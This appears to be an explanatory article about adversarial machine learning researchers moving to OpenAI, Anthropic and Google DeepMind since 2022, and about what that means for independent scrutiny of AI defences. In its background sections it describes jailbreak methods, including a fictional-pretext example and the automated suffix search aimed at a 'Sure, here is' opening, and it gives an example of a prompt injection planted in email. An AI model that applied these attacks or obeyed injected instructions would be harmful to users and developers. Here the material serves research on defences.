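# The movement of adversarial machine learning researchers into frontier AI developers since 2022

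## What adversarial machine learning researchers do and why their employer matters

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. Its researchers build inputs that make a model fail, measure how often it fails, and try to design models that are more robust, meaning better at behaving as intended under attack. Since 2022, many of the field's best-known members have joined, advised or sat on the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are called frontier developers because they train the most capable general AI models. Other researchers have founded companies that test and protect such models. How much this matters depends on how the field discovers that a defence does not work, and on who discovers it.

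### Attacks on images and on language models

The early targets were spam filters and image classifiers, programs that label pictures. The field is older than 2014, the year people often give as its start, when researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool a deep neural network. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini has conceded that one of his own papers encouraged the mistaken date, and that papers titled "Adversarial Machine Learning" appeared well before 2014.

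An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2018) shows a picture of a dog that a classifier labelled guacamole with 99.99% confidence. People can barely see the alteration in such a picture. If a classifier $f$ gives a picture $x$ its correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a picture $x'$ such that $f(x') \neq y$ and the distance $\|x' - x\|$ is below a small limit. A common limit lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. The attacker computes which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error most, takes a small step that way, trims the result back inside the limit, and repeats.

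Language models brought two further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot may refuse to tell a user how to pick a neighbour's lock, then give the instructions when the user claims to be a novelist writing a burglary scene. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material a model reads to divert it from its user's task. If someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, one message might contain an order to forward a contract to an outside address, and the assistant might forward it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a jailbreaking user works against the model's developer, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user.

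Attacks on language models are much harder to define, find and judge than attacks on image models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the field may be making no real progress on language models. There is no natural limit on how far an attacker may alter a request, and no formal definition of a "harmful" answer, so researchers commonly ask another language model to judge. The pixel-by-pixel search used on images also works badly on text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. Both papers report that skilled people still found better attacks than automated methods did. The supply of skilled attackers, and what they are free to do, therefore matters more than it would if anyone could download a program that worked as well.

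### How a defence gets published and broken

In adversarial machine learning, a team typically publishes a defence and reports that existing attacks fail against it. Another team later publishes an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence, which removes most or all of the claimed protection, and the first team concedes.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the 13 defence papers at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Nine of them claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof. Six of the nine broke completely and a seventh in part. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) took 13 more defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. The second result is worse because researchers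 had apparently learned from the first. Almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017 and nearly all did by 2020, so the teams were attacking their own defences but missing the attacks that broke them.

One of the thirteen defences shows how a careful team can test its own work with too weak an attack. In this defence, a classifier names the object in a picture, and a detector for that class then rejects the picture if it doesn't look genuine. The team's attack fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all the wrong-class detectors at once. But an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class the classifier has named, so the attack wasted most of its very small allowance of pixel changes. Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong class in advance, pushed the classifier to it, used the rest of the allowance on that class's detector, and repeated this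 for every wrong class. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. They had expected this defence to survive, and wrote that the team "seemed to have done everything right".

The claim is "withdrawn" afterwards only in a loose sense. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the teams behind all thirteen defences before submitting their paper. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked and the thirteenth did not reply.

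Carlini (2020) argued in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that someone who has spent six months building a defence has no reason to try seriously to break it, because success would leave them with nothing to publish. He did not accuse anyone of cheating; good attacks take a lot of time, researchers have little of it, and nobody insists on them. This is still a conflict of interest, because a private stake could influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. Peer review catches only some of the resulting errors. Carlini counted between fifty and a hundred defence submissions at each major conference, too many for the few reviewers who know how to check one.

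Outside attackers aren't neutral either. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited by 16 review articles and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Zhang notes that an attack paper needs only one failure, while a defence has to hold against every attack, and that attackers often choose conditions that favour their attack. The routine works because attackers gain when a defence breaks and defenders gain when it holds, so it stops working when the same person or company is on both sides.

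The routine has carried over to language models. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Defenders had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but many had tested against a fixed list of old attacks. Two defences that reword the model's instructions let through as little as 1% of the attacks on such a list, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence.

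It is uncertain whether re-tests of this kind will continue. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (February 2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues predicted that such re-tests would become rare because large models are so expensive to run and attacking them takes so much labour. Nasr and colleagues published one eight months later, but it is a weak counterexample because nine of its 14 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One paper cannot settle the matter, but this one suggests that developers' staff can be good critics of a defence in which their employer has no stake.

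### Where the researchers worked before 2022

University and company researchers were already writing papers together before 2022, so the movement was not simply a matter of AI companies hiring attackers away from universities, as is commonly thought. The 2018 paper on ICLR defences came from MIT and Berkeley, but by the time it was presented Carlini was already at Google Brain, a Google research group that later merged with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. The 2020 paper came from researchers at Stanford, Google, Tübingen and MIT.

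Carlini received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2018 and has worked for companies ever since, so he left academia four years before 2022. He joined Anthropic from Google DeepMind in March 2025, partly because he was frustrated by the friction he met there in publishing his research, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). A couple of author lists cannot show what share of the field worked in industry, but they do show that not everyone was at a university when the movement began.

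A researcher's employer also mattered less in those years. All thirteen defences in the 2020 study had source code available, either publicly or on request. The models were small enough that a doctoral student at Stanford and a scientist at Google could run the same defence on their own machines, with full access to the model's internals, and publish an attack that broke it without needing the owner's permission.

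### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and soon the systems most worth attacking were closed commercial products. The people who attacked them had often attacked earlier systems too. Robey's 2024 University of Pennsylvania dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, opens with altered images and ends with jailbreaks. Researchers had normally tested models with full knowledge of them, but Schwinn and colleagues observe that an outsider can now often only send text to a company's interface and read what comes back.

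The company can also change the product at any time without telling anyone. Schwinn and colleagues give an example. In 2023 a team found that attacks it had developed on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones, but shortly afterwards some of the commercial models resisted those attacks. Outsiders could not tell whether the developers had made the models more robust or had added a filter that caught only that family of attacks. The difference matters because a new variant may get past such a filter. Rando and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers who don't know which version they tested can neither reproduce a result nor judge progress.

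Schwinn and colleagues urge universities to concentrate on open-weight models, which anyone can still download and run. They acknowledge that a researcher who studies only the model can miss weaknesses in the filters and user monitoring that surround it in a real product.

Outside attack work and red-teaming used to look alike but have become more distinct. Outside attack work means attacks on a model or defence by people whom its developer neither employs nor pays. Red-teaming means attacking a system at its owner's request to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers may see far more of the system than outside attackers do, and their findings can lead straight to a repair, but the owner has a say in what they attack and what the public hears.

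### Five tests of independence

Researchers who attack AI models are independent if they can choose a target, test it and publish the results without the developer's consent, and have no stake in the outcome. A university affiliation does not guarantee this independence, and five questions are a better guide to it.

- Who employs the attacker? A salary is the plainest stake there is. The answer can be two employers at once, in what is known as a dual role: a university post held together with a job, leave appointment, board seat, advisory role or shareholding at an AI company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to observe cooling-off periods when they move between audit work and industry, in either direction.
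- Who pays for the work? Money for a project often comes from somewhere other than the researcher's employer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators who depend on a developer for future work may soften their findings. Philanthropic money avoids that problem, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the developers pay into a common fund.
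- Who grants access to the model? Developers decide who gets in and in what form, and researchers who probe a model without an invitation risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).
- Who must approve publication? Company staff usually face publication review, the internal approval a company requires before its staff may release a paper. Outsiders with special access can face something similar, since Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Coordinated disclosure is a milder restriction: the researcher tells the affected developer of a flaw first and publishes after an agreed delay. A delay still ends in a publication, which a veto does not.
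- Who owns the target? A company that tests its own model has the defender's problem from the 2020 study, with a product launch on top. Rumman Chowdhury, in a keynote that Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports, described the standard practice as companies that "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

These tests will not catch every bias, and they do not measure skill or knowledge. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal, and political or ideological ones as harder to identify. Brundage and colleagues argue that serious assurance needs non-public information, which the developer has to provide, normally under a contract. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body, makes a related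 case in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which presents outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". There is therefore a tension between access and independence, at least while developers can refuse access.

A professor at a public university might want to test the jailbreak filter on a developer's chatbot. The developer gives her a grant that pays her doctoral student, opens a private interface on which the student can switch the filter on and off, and asks to read any paper sixty days before she submits it. She is independent in employment, because the university can't easily dismiss her for an awkward finding. She is not independent in payment, because next year's money for the student comes from the company she is testing, or in access, because the developer can close the interface at any time. Her independence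 in approval depends on one clause of the contract. If the sixty days exist so that the company can repair the flaw, this is coordinated disclosure and she is independent, though her paper is delayed. If the company may also refuse publication, she is not. She is independent in ownership, because she holds no shares in the company and her university has no stake in the chatbot.

Her paper would carry only the university's name. She could pass all five tests by taking a public grant and attacking an open-weight model on the university's machines, but then she would learn nothing about how the developer's filter performs.

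## Who moved, where and on what terms

Identifying a researcher's employer takes some checking, though it should be the easiest of the five questions to answer. A few people announce a change of job. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, published a shortened version of the note he had sent to colleagues on leaving Google DeepMind. OpenAI (2024) announced that Zico Kolter, the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Machine Learning Department, had joined its board. Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, explained on X his departure from OpenAI and his return, in posts that the Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026) and the news site Infobae quoted.

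For most others, the best evidence is the employer listed under their names on papers. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) listed employers in July 2023, and Nasr and colleagues listed theirs in October 2025. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) signed *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a post on Anthropic's website, which is good evidence that they work there. The evidence for Christopher Choquette-Choo is an undated profile, *Christopher Choquette Choo*, from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. An affiliation on a paper shows only that someone had moved by then, so some dates below begin with "by".

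| Date | Person | Earlier post | New post | Kind of move | University post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Aleksander Madry | Professor, MIT | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | Leave of absence | Kept, on leave | Infobae |
| By July 2023 | Milad Nasr | Doctoral student, University of Massachusetts Amherst | Google DeepMind | Hire | None | Zou and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | Director, OpenAI | Board seat | Kept | OpenAI |
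| March 2025 | Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Hire, at first for one year | None | Carlini |
| By October 2025 | Milad Nasr | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Hire | None | Nasr and colleagues |
| By April 2026 | Milad Nasr | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hire | None | Carlini and colleagues |
| By April 2026 | Andreas Terzis | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Hire | None | Carlini and colleagues |
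| May 2026 | Aleksander Madry | OpenAI | None announced | Resignation | Kept, on leave | Infobae |
| October 2026 | Aleksander Madry | None announced | OpenAI, title not announced | Return | Kept, on leave | Infobae |
| Undated | Christopher Choquette-Choo | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Hire | None | MATS |
| October 2025 | Florian Tramèr | Stanford (2020) | ETH Zürich | Stayed in universities | Yes | Nasr and colleagues |
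| October 2025 | Jamie Hayes, Chawin Sitawarin | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Stayed | None | Nasr and colleagues |

Most of these moves were from one developer to another. Carlini, Nasr, Terzis and Choquette-Choo together made five such moves. Only Madry, Nasr and Kolter joined a developer from a university. Nasr had been a student, and Madry and Kolter kept their professorships. The table's dozen rows are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field.

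### Madry at OpenAI

Madry comes closest to that picture. He made his name in robustness, and in 2023 Zou and colleagues still ranked a defence for image classifiers that he and others had published in 2018 among the state of the art. They added that hardly anyone used such defences, because they are slow, make a model worse at ordinary pictures and stop only a narrow range of attacks. While at MIT, he also co-wrote the 2020 paper that broke thirteen defences.

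Aleksander Madry joined OpenAI in 2023 and set up its Preparedness team, which evaluates the company's most advanced models before release for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and models acting with more autonomy. He was known for research on attacks against models, whereas Preparedness mostly studies the harm that models could do to people.

In July 2024 OpenAI removed Mądry as leader of the team. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company had told staff he was moving to a different role in its research organisation. According to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, the new job concerned AI reasoning, and OpenAI said he would still do core safety work.

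CNBC gave no reason for the change but described the events around it. In May OpenAI had disbanded its team on long-term risks after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products. Less than a week after OpenAI reassigned Madry, a group of Democratic senators wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, with questions about safety. The dates alone are poor evidence that OpenAI was pushing out its safety leaders, because the senators' letter came after the reassignment and Madry stayed for nearly two more years.

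He left in May 2026, saying he wanted to work on how AI could transform the economy, including how companies make decisions. On 19 October 2026 he announced that "what I thought was leaving OpenAI became more of a sabbatical". He wrote that AI progress had entered a different regime and that safety now had to be a central priority.

OpenAI had asked Madry to return. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted Madry to work with him on the pace and implications of AI progress and how they should shape the company's strategy. Altman thanked Madry for accepting "our request". A month earlier, OpenAI had rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses such capabilities. Infobae noted that neither Pachocki nor Madry mentioned a job title, and OpenAI issued no statement beyond the personal posts.

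His terms with MIT are less certain. In 2024 CNBC reported, citing MIT's website, that he was on leave as director of the Center for Deployable Machine Learning and as a faculty lead of the AI Policy Forum. Infobae wrote in October 2026, without giving a source, that he was still on leave from his professorship. If so, MIT has kept a post open for him for about three years, including the five months when he did not work for OpenAI.

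### Carlini at Google and Anthropic

Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, straight after his doctorate, and stayed with Google for seven years. On 5 March 2025 he announced that he would join Anthropic for one year. He had considered starting a security nonprofit, which had several interested funders, and had briefly considered applying for a university post, but he wanted to influence the design of models before their release. After the year at Anthropic, he said, he might do independent research, go to a university or stay.

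Carlini was still at Anthropic in June 2026, fifteen months after he announced a one-year stay. In February, near the end of that year, he wrote about having a team of Claude models build a compiler. Anthropic's 7 April assessment of its Mythos Preview model listed him as first author, and on 24 April Wilson and Gray (2026), in *Feature Interview*, introduced him on their security podcast as being from Anthropic. The latest evidence is a note Willison posted on 15 June about press reports that Carlini and two Anthropic colleagues were meeting the US Commerce Department that day, during a dispute over export controls on the company's models.

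The length of Carlini's contract was unusual, and so were Anthropic's assurances that he could do the research he cared about. He conceded that the assurances were "some special treatment" and that he did not know whether anyone else could get the same. His terms are therefore a poor guide to those of a less famous colleague hired in the same month.

### Six authors of a 2023 jailbreak paper

The author list of a single paper gives a fixed group of people to follow. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that a computer could find jailbreaks for language models, which until then had mostly taken human ingenuity. They added a suffix, a short string of text that can look like gibberish, to a request that a chatbot would refuse. They then searched for the suffix that made the model most likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", on the theory that a model that has started to comply will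 usually continue. If $x$ is the request with its suffix and $t$ is the desired opening, the search tries to minimize $-\log p(t \mid x)$.

In each round of the search, the program works out which replacements look most promising for every position in the suffix, tries a random sample of them and keeps whichever works best. Nasr and colleagues put the search at 500 rounds of 512 tries, or about 256,000 tries in all, for a suffix of only 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads).

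The search requires access to a model's internals, so Zou and colleagues ran it on small open models and then tried the resulting suffixes on commercial ones. The suffixes produced 99 out of 100 harmful behaviours on the open model Vicuna. They worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

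"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" had six authors. Andy Zou was affiliated with both Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Zifan Wang was at the Center for AI Safety, Matt Fredrikson at Carnegie Mellon, and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and the Bosch Center for AI. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr were at Google DeepMind, so two of the six already worked for a company whose chatbot they were attacking.

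Nasr has moved the most. His CV, which includes a paper from 2022, lists a doctorate begun in 2018 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He was at Google DeepMind by July 2023, at OpenAI by October 2025 and at Anthropic by April 2026. He and Carlini wrote the 2023 paper as colleagues, the October 2025 paper as employees of rival companies, and the April 2026 post as colleagues again. Kolter joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in August 2024, while still running his department at Carnegie Mellon. He was also chief expert at Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. The 2026 employers of Zou, Wang and Fredrikson are unconfirmed.

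At least three of the six authors have therefore gone on to a post at a developer whose model the paper broke, compared with two who held one in 2023. The change is smaller than it looks, because Carlini and Nasr already worked for one such company and now work for another. Of the four authors who did not work for Google, only Kolter has a confirmed new tie to a developer, his seat on OpenAI's board. The change would still matter if the same team wanted to repeat the paper, because Anthropic's employees would have to attack Claude and publish the result, and an OpenAI director would have to put his name to an attack on ChatGPT.

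The evidence here covers only six people, so a move by Zou, Wang or Fredrikson could change this picture a good deal.

### Departures from Google DeepMind's security researchers

Four researchers who worked on model security at Google DeepMind have since moved to its rivals. Carlini, Nasr and Terzis are at Anthropic, and Choquette-Choo is on OpenAI's Alignment team. Terzis signed the October 2025 paper from Google DeepMind and, six months later, the Anthropic post. At Google DeepMind, Choquette-Choo was on the Privacy and Security Research team, where, according to MATS, he led privacy and security evaluations for the company's frontier models.

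Some researchers remained in the group after these departures. The October 2025 paper, published seven months after Carlini left, had six Google DeepMind authors, including Jamie Hayes and Chawin Sitawarin. Of the six, only Terzis is confirmed to have moved since.

Many other people were leaving at the same time as the security researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Google DeepMind hired about twelve of these staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic hired 22 for each departure in 2025, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the twelve months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14%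 to OpenAI.

The four security researchers went where a large share of their departing colleagues went, possibly for the same reasons. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Zeki's founder also pointed to tighter publication rules, which may have contributed to both Carlini's frustration over publishing and the wider departures. The figures can't show how much of the movement was due to those rules and how much to money.

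None of the four went to Meta, though Meta hired about a fifth of everyone who left. With only four people, this could easily be chance, but it could also result from how such moves are found. Nasr and Terzis are traceable because they kept putting their names on papers and posts. A move to Meta by someone who then stopped publishing on security would not appear in the record.

### Researchers who stayed in universities

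Florian Tramèr has stayed in universities. He was at Stanford when he led the 2020 paper on thirteen defences, and in October 2025 he was at ETH Zürich. Of his three co-authors on that paper, Carlini works for Anthropic and Madry is at OpenAI on leave from MIT.

Tramèr kept working with the people who left. He was one of five main contributors to the October 2025 paper, with Nasr, then at OpenAI, Carlini at Anthropic, Sitawarin at Google DeepMind, and Sander Schulhoff of HackAPrompt, a group that runs contests in attacking language models. Harsh Chaudhari of Northeastern University was also an author. Tramèr and Carlini have been writing papers together since at least 2020.

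Nobody in the table moved to a public institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or from a developer back to a university. Madry had the best opportunity to return to a university in May 2026, when a professorship was open to him, but he returned to OpenAI. The lack of such cases is only weak evidence that they are rare, because government testers whose findings appear under their institute's name are as hard to trace as company researchers who have stopped publishing.

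### What a list of moves cannot show

Nobody keeps a roster of adversarial machine learning researchers, so there is no way to tell what share of the field these nine names represent. Zeki's figures don't help, because they cover ten companies and no universities. They also leave out managers and executives, so they would not have included Madry while he ran Preparedness, or Kolter on the board.

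A list built from news reports exaggerates departures, because reporters cover well-known researchers such as Madry and people rarely announce that they are staying at a university. A list built from author affiliations undercounts them, because it misses anyone who joined a company and published nothing afterwards. It is hard to say which error is larger.

Most of the terms are also private. Neither side has to disclose salaries, shares or publication clauses, and Carlini's special treatment is public only because he chose to mention it. Researchers can keep their shares after leaving, so someone who has gone back to a university could own part of the company whose model she is attacking. A table of employers would list her as a professor and omit that stake.

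A researcher's employer is also a poor guide to what they work on. Madry went from robustness to catastrophic risks, then to reasoning, then to questions of strategy. Hadi Salman, who wrote a doctorate on reliable machine learning under Madry at MIT, describes himself on an undated home page as a research lead at OpenAI who works on "advancing the frontier of large language models". He may still be as interested in robustness, but the job he describes is building more capable models. A count of the robustness researchers at developers would probably overestimate how many still work on robustness.

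Carlini's work is only partly adversarial machine learning. The post he signed in April 2026 is about how well a model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. According to his MATS profile, he studies "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models", and only the things people do to a model count as adversarial machine learning.

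## The case that the movement weakens public research and outside scrutiny

When leading researchers join AI companies, universities lose people who could have checked those companies' claims about their products. Many scholars think this leaves the public worse off. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes this case. Bruce Schneier is a computer security specialist, but most others who make the argument study economics, law or science policy. They write about AI research as a whole, so their argument does not apply directly to robustness research.

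### High pay and team science

Sanders and Schneier object first to the pay. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. The two writers connect such offers to the old software industry legend of the "10x engineer", who supposedly has ten times the impact of a colleague.

In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, published on Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier cite research against the idea that scientific progress depends on individual stars. A study of papers from 1900 to 2011 found that larger collaborations consistently had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. Nobel laureates have also published with increasingly large teams. Sanders and Schneier conclude that companies would speed up science more by building strong institutions than by recruiting stars, because institutions outlast any one person and share decisions among committees, advisory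 boards and peer reviewers. They also fear that the departures threaten the "independent critique and ethical scrutiny" that they think universities provide better than companies.

If star researchers matter as little as Sanders and Schneier believe, universities should be able to lose a few of them without much harm. The best reply is that a professor matters as the head of a group, and the group suffers when she leaves. Adversarial machine learning gives some support to both sides. The large re-tests of other people's defences had three authors in 2018, four in 2020 and 14 in 2025, so the work has become more of a team effort, but Carlini was an author of all three.

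### From a professor's departure to an untested product

The argument about robustness starts from the field's experience that a defence is worth little until someone with no stake in its survival has tried hard to break it. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explain in general terms why universities suit this work. They define academic authority as the capacity to produce, evaluate and validate knowledge independently of political or commercial power. It rests more on shared practices such as peer review and open methods than on credentials. They argue that universities are finding it harder to question, reproduce or contest the leading models because companies keep them secret.

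The case also rests on how researchers are trained. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, which draws on work by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, says that much deep learning know-how exists only in the heads of the scientists who do the work. Attacks on language models probably depend on such know-how even more, since skilled people still find better attacks than automated methods do. A student can read how Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences and still not know what to try first on a fourteenth. She learns that by working with someone who knows, usually during a doctorate.

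When a professor leaves, public research therefore loses the students she would have trained as well as her own future papers. Suppose she supervises six doctoral students, each of whom takes six years, so that one graduates every year. She then spends three years at a company, about as long as Madry's leave from MIT appears to have lasted, and admits no new students. If her existing students all finish on time, one still graduates in each of the first six years after she leaves, and then nobody does for three years. A count of graduates during those first six years would not show the loss.

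Students sometimes leave a university with their professor. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, from the Becker Friedman Institute, reports that when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, sold Google a start-up that had grown out of his university group, two of his graduate students moved with him. Even the best universities also struggle to recruit and keep doctoral students in AI, according to a press report quoted by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh in *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers*.

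Before ChatGPT, many companies let established professors keep a part-time university post and continue training students. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that professors disagree about whether such arrangements have become rarer. If they have, universities now lose more student training each time a professor leaves for a company than they used to.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that the number of professors leaving for AI companies rose sharply in 2026, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who has worked on adversarial attacks, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford both joined Meta that July. Gonzalez says professors would ideally learn from industry and return to teach, but he expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay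 at their companies, because it would be very hard to give up those resources for a university where students have so little equipment.

Once enough testers have joined AI developers, the company that sells a model knows the most about its weaknesses. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, call this concentration of expertise a "Silicon Tower". They note that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can use. Even a skilled outside attacker therefore starts testing later.

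The public then depends on what the company decides to release, and companies can refuse to approve a paper. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) say that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after she disagreed with senior managers about a paper on the risks of large language models. They fear that companies will discourage research that conflicts with their commercial interests.

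In 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, an academic, showed that commercial face-recognition systems had racial and gender biases. Brookings cites this work as the sort of outside check that society needs, but Gebru was working for Microsoft at the time. Working for a company did not prevent such scrutiny then, though it apparently did later, when she was at Google.

The worry extends beyond computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic have hired three leading economists who study AI's effect on jobs, and that some observers think company backing can distort how researchers approach their work. Employers have a more direct stake in robustness research, because unflattering results are about their own products.

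### Whether companies narrow the range of research

Some who hold this view also argue that companies influence which questions the whole field asks. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued in Science (in an article introduced by MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*) that companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. According to their figures, as reported by Brookings, companies hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, while companies in the life sciences hired between 30% and 40%. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Most of this happened before ChatGPT, so the movement since 2022 continues an older trend.

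Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested the claim about questions directly. They used software to sort AI papers into topics and then measured how varied the topics were. One of their measures, called Rao-Stirling, is

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the research on topic $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$. The score is high when researchers spread their work evenly over topics that have little in common. Klinger and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, and repeated this 30 times. The company papers were less varied on every measure.

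Their second test is less convincing. They compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each published, and made 18 estimates of the difference between companies and others. Only five were clearly distinguishable from zero, though all five showed companies to be narrower. They also caution that their analysis is descriptive and can't show that companies caused the rest of the field to narrow.

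They found that company papers were more likely than other papers to be about adversarial examples, while university researchers specialised more in conventional security topics such as software vulnerabilities, so there was no sign in 2020 that companies neglected adversarial machine learning. They also found that the organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain. Many of the field's best-known papers came from those four universities. A professor who stays at one of them may be free to attack any product and still choose the same questions as her former colleagues in industry.

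*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) found something similar in about 9,000 AI papers with public code. Papers by university researchers alone were still the most common and differed clearly from those with company authors. Mixed teams, however, tended to take up industry's questions and working habits, and their papers and code were more successful. The 2025 re-test by Nasr and colleagues had both university and company authors. That may raise concern about the choice of targets, but it's hardly a reason to doubt the attack results, since the attacks either worked or did not.

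### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the researchers who leave are hard to replace. Sanders and Schneier rely on *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki, Hain and two colleagues. Its model suggests that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers ten years into their careers with average citations. The two groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone. Still, these early-career researchers might otherwise have started their own university groups.

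Professors who take leave to join AI developers may weaken public research more than those who resign. When a professor resigns, the university can hire a successor, and the loss is the difference between her group and the successor's. When she takes three years of leave and keeps her post, the university may not replace her. A list of departures would make the resignation look like the more serious loss.

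A second assumption is that researchers publish less, or differently, after they move. *Intelligenza artificiale* (De Agostini, 2026), an Italian summary of an article in The Atlantic, gives an estimated 65% fall in publications among those who leave universities for industry. But it adds that what companies still publish tends to be about safety, so robustness research may have suffered less than other subjects. Company researchers also sometimes publish attacks on their employer's models. Carlini and Nasr, while at Google, helped write the 2023 jailbreak paper that broke Google's own model. That is one paper, and outsiders led it, but it's the type of paper that should disappear if this view is right.

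The third assumption, that the people who remain can't do the same work, is the most doubtful. Some of them can't, because they lack computing power. Brookings reports that in 2021 companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities' models, and that Canada's public computing service could meet only 20% of academic demand for AI chips in recent years. But the remaining professors would have been just as short of chips if nobody had left. Supporting the argument would require cases in which a university group had the equipment and access to attack a model and lacked only the people. Gonzalez's account suggests that the two shortages worsen each other, since professors leave partly to get computing power, but it doesn't show that keeping them would have been enough.

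### Proposed remedies

Sanders and Schneier want universities to offer something different instead of competing on pay. Their first proposal is for public institutions to build models in the public interest, such as Apertus, a language model from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zürich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its makers have published its weights, code, data and development process, and don't intend it to compete with the frontier developers' models.

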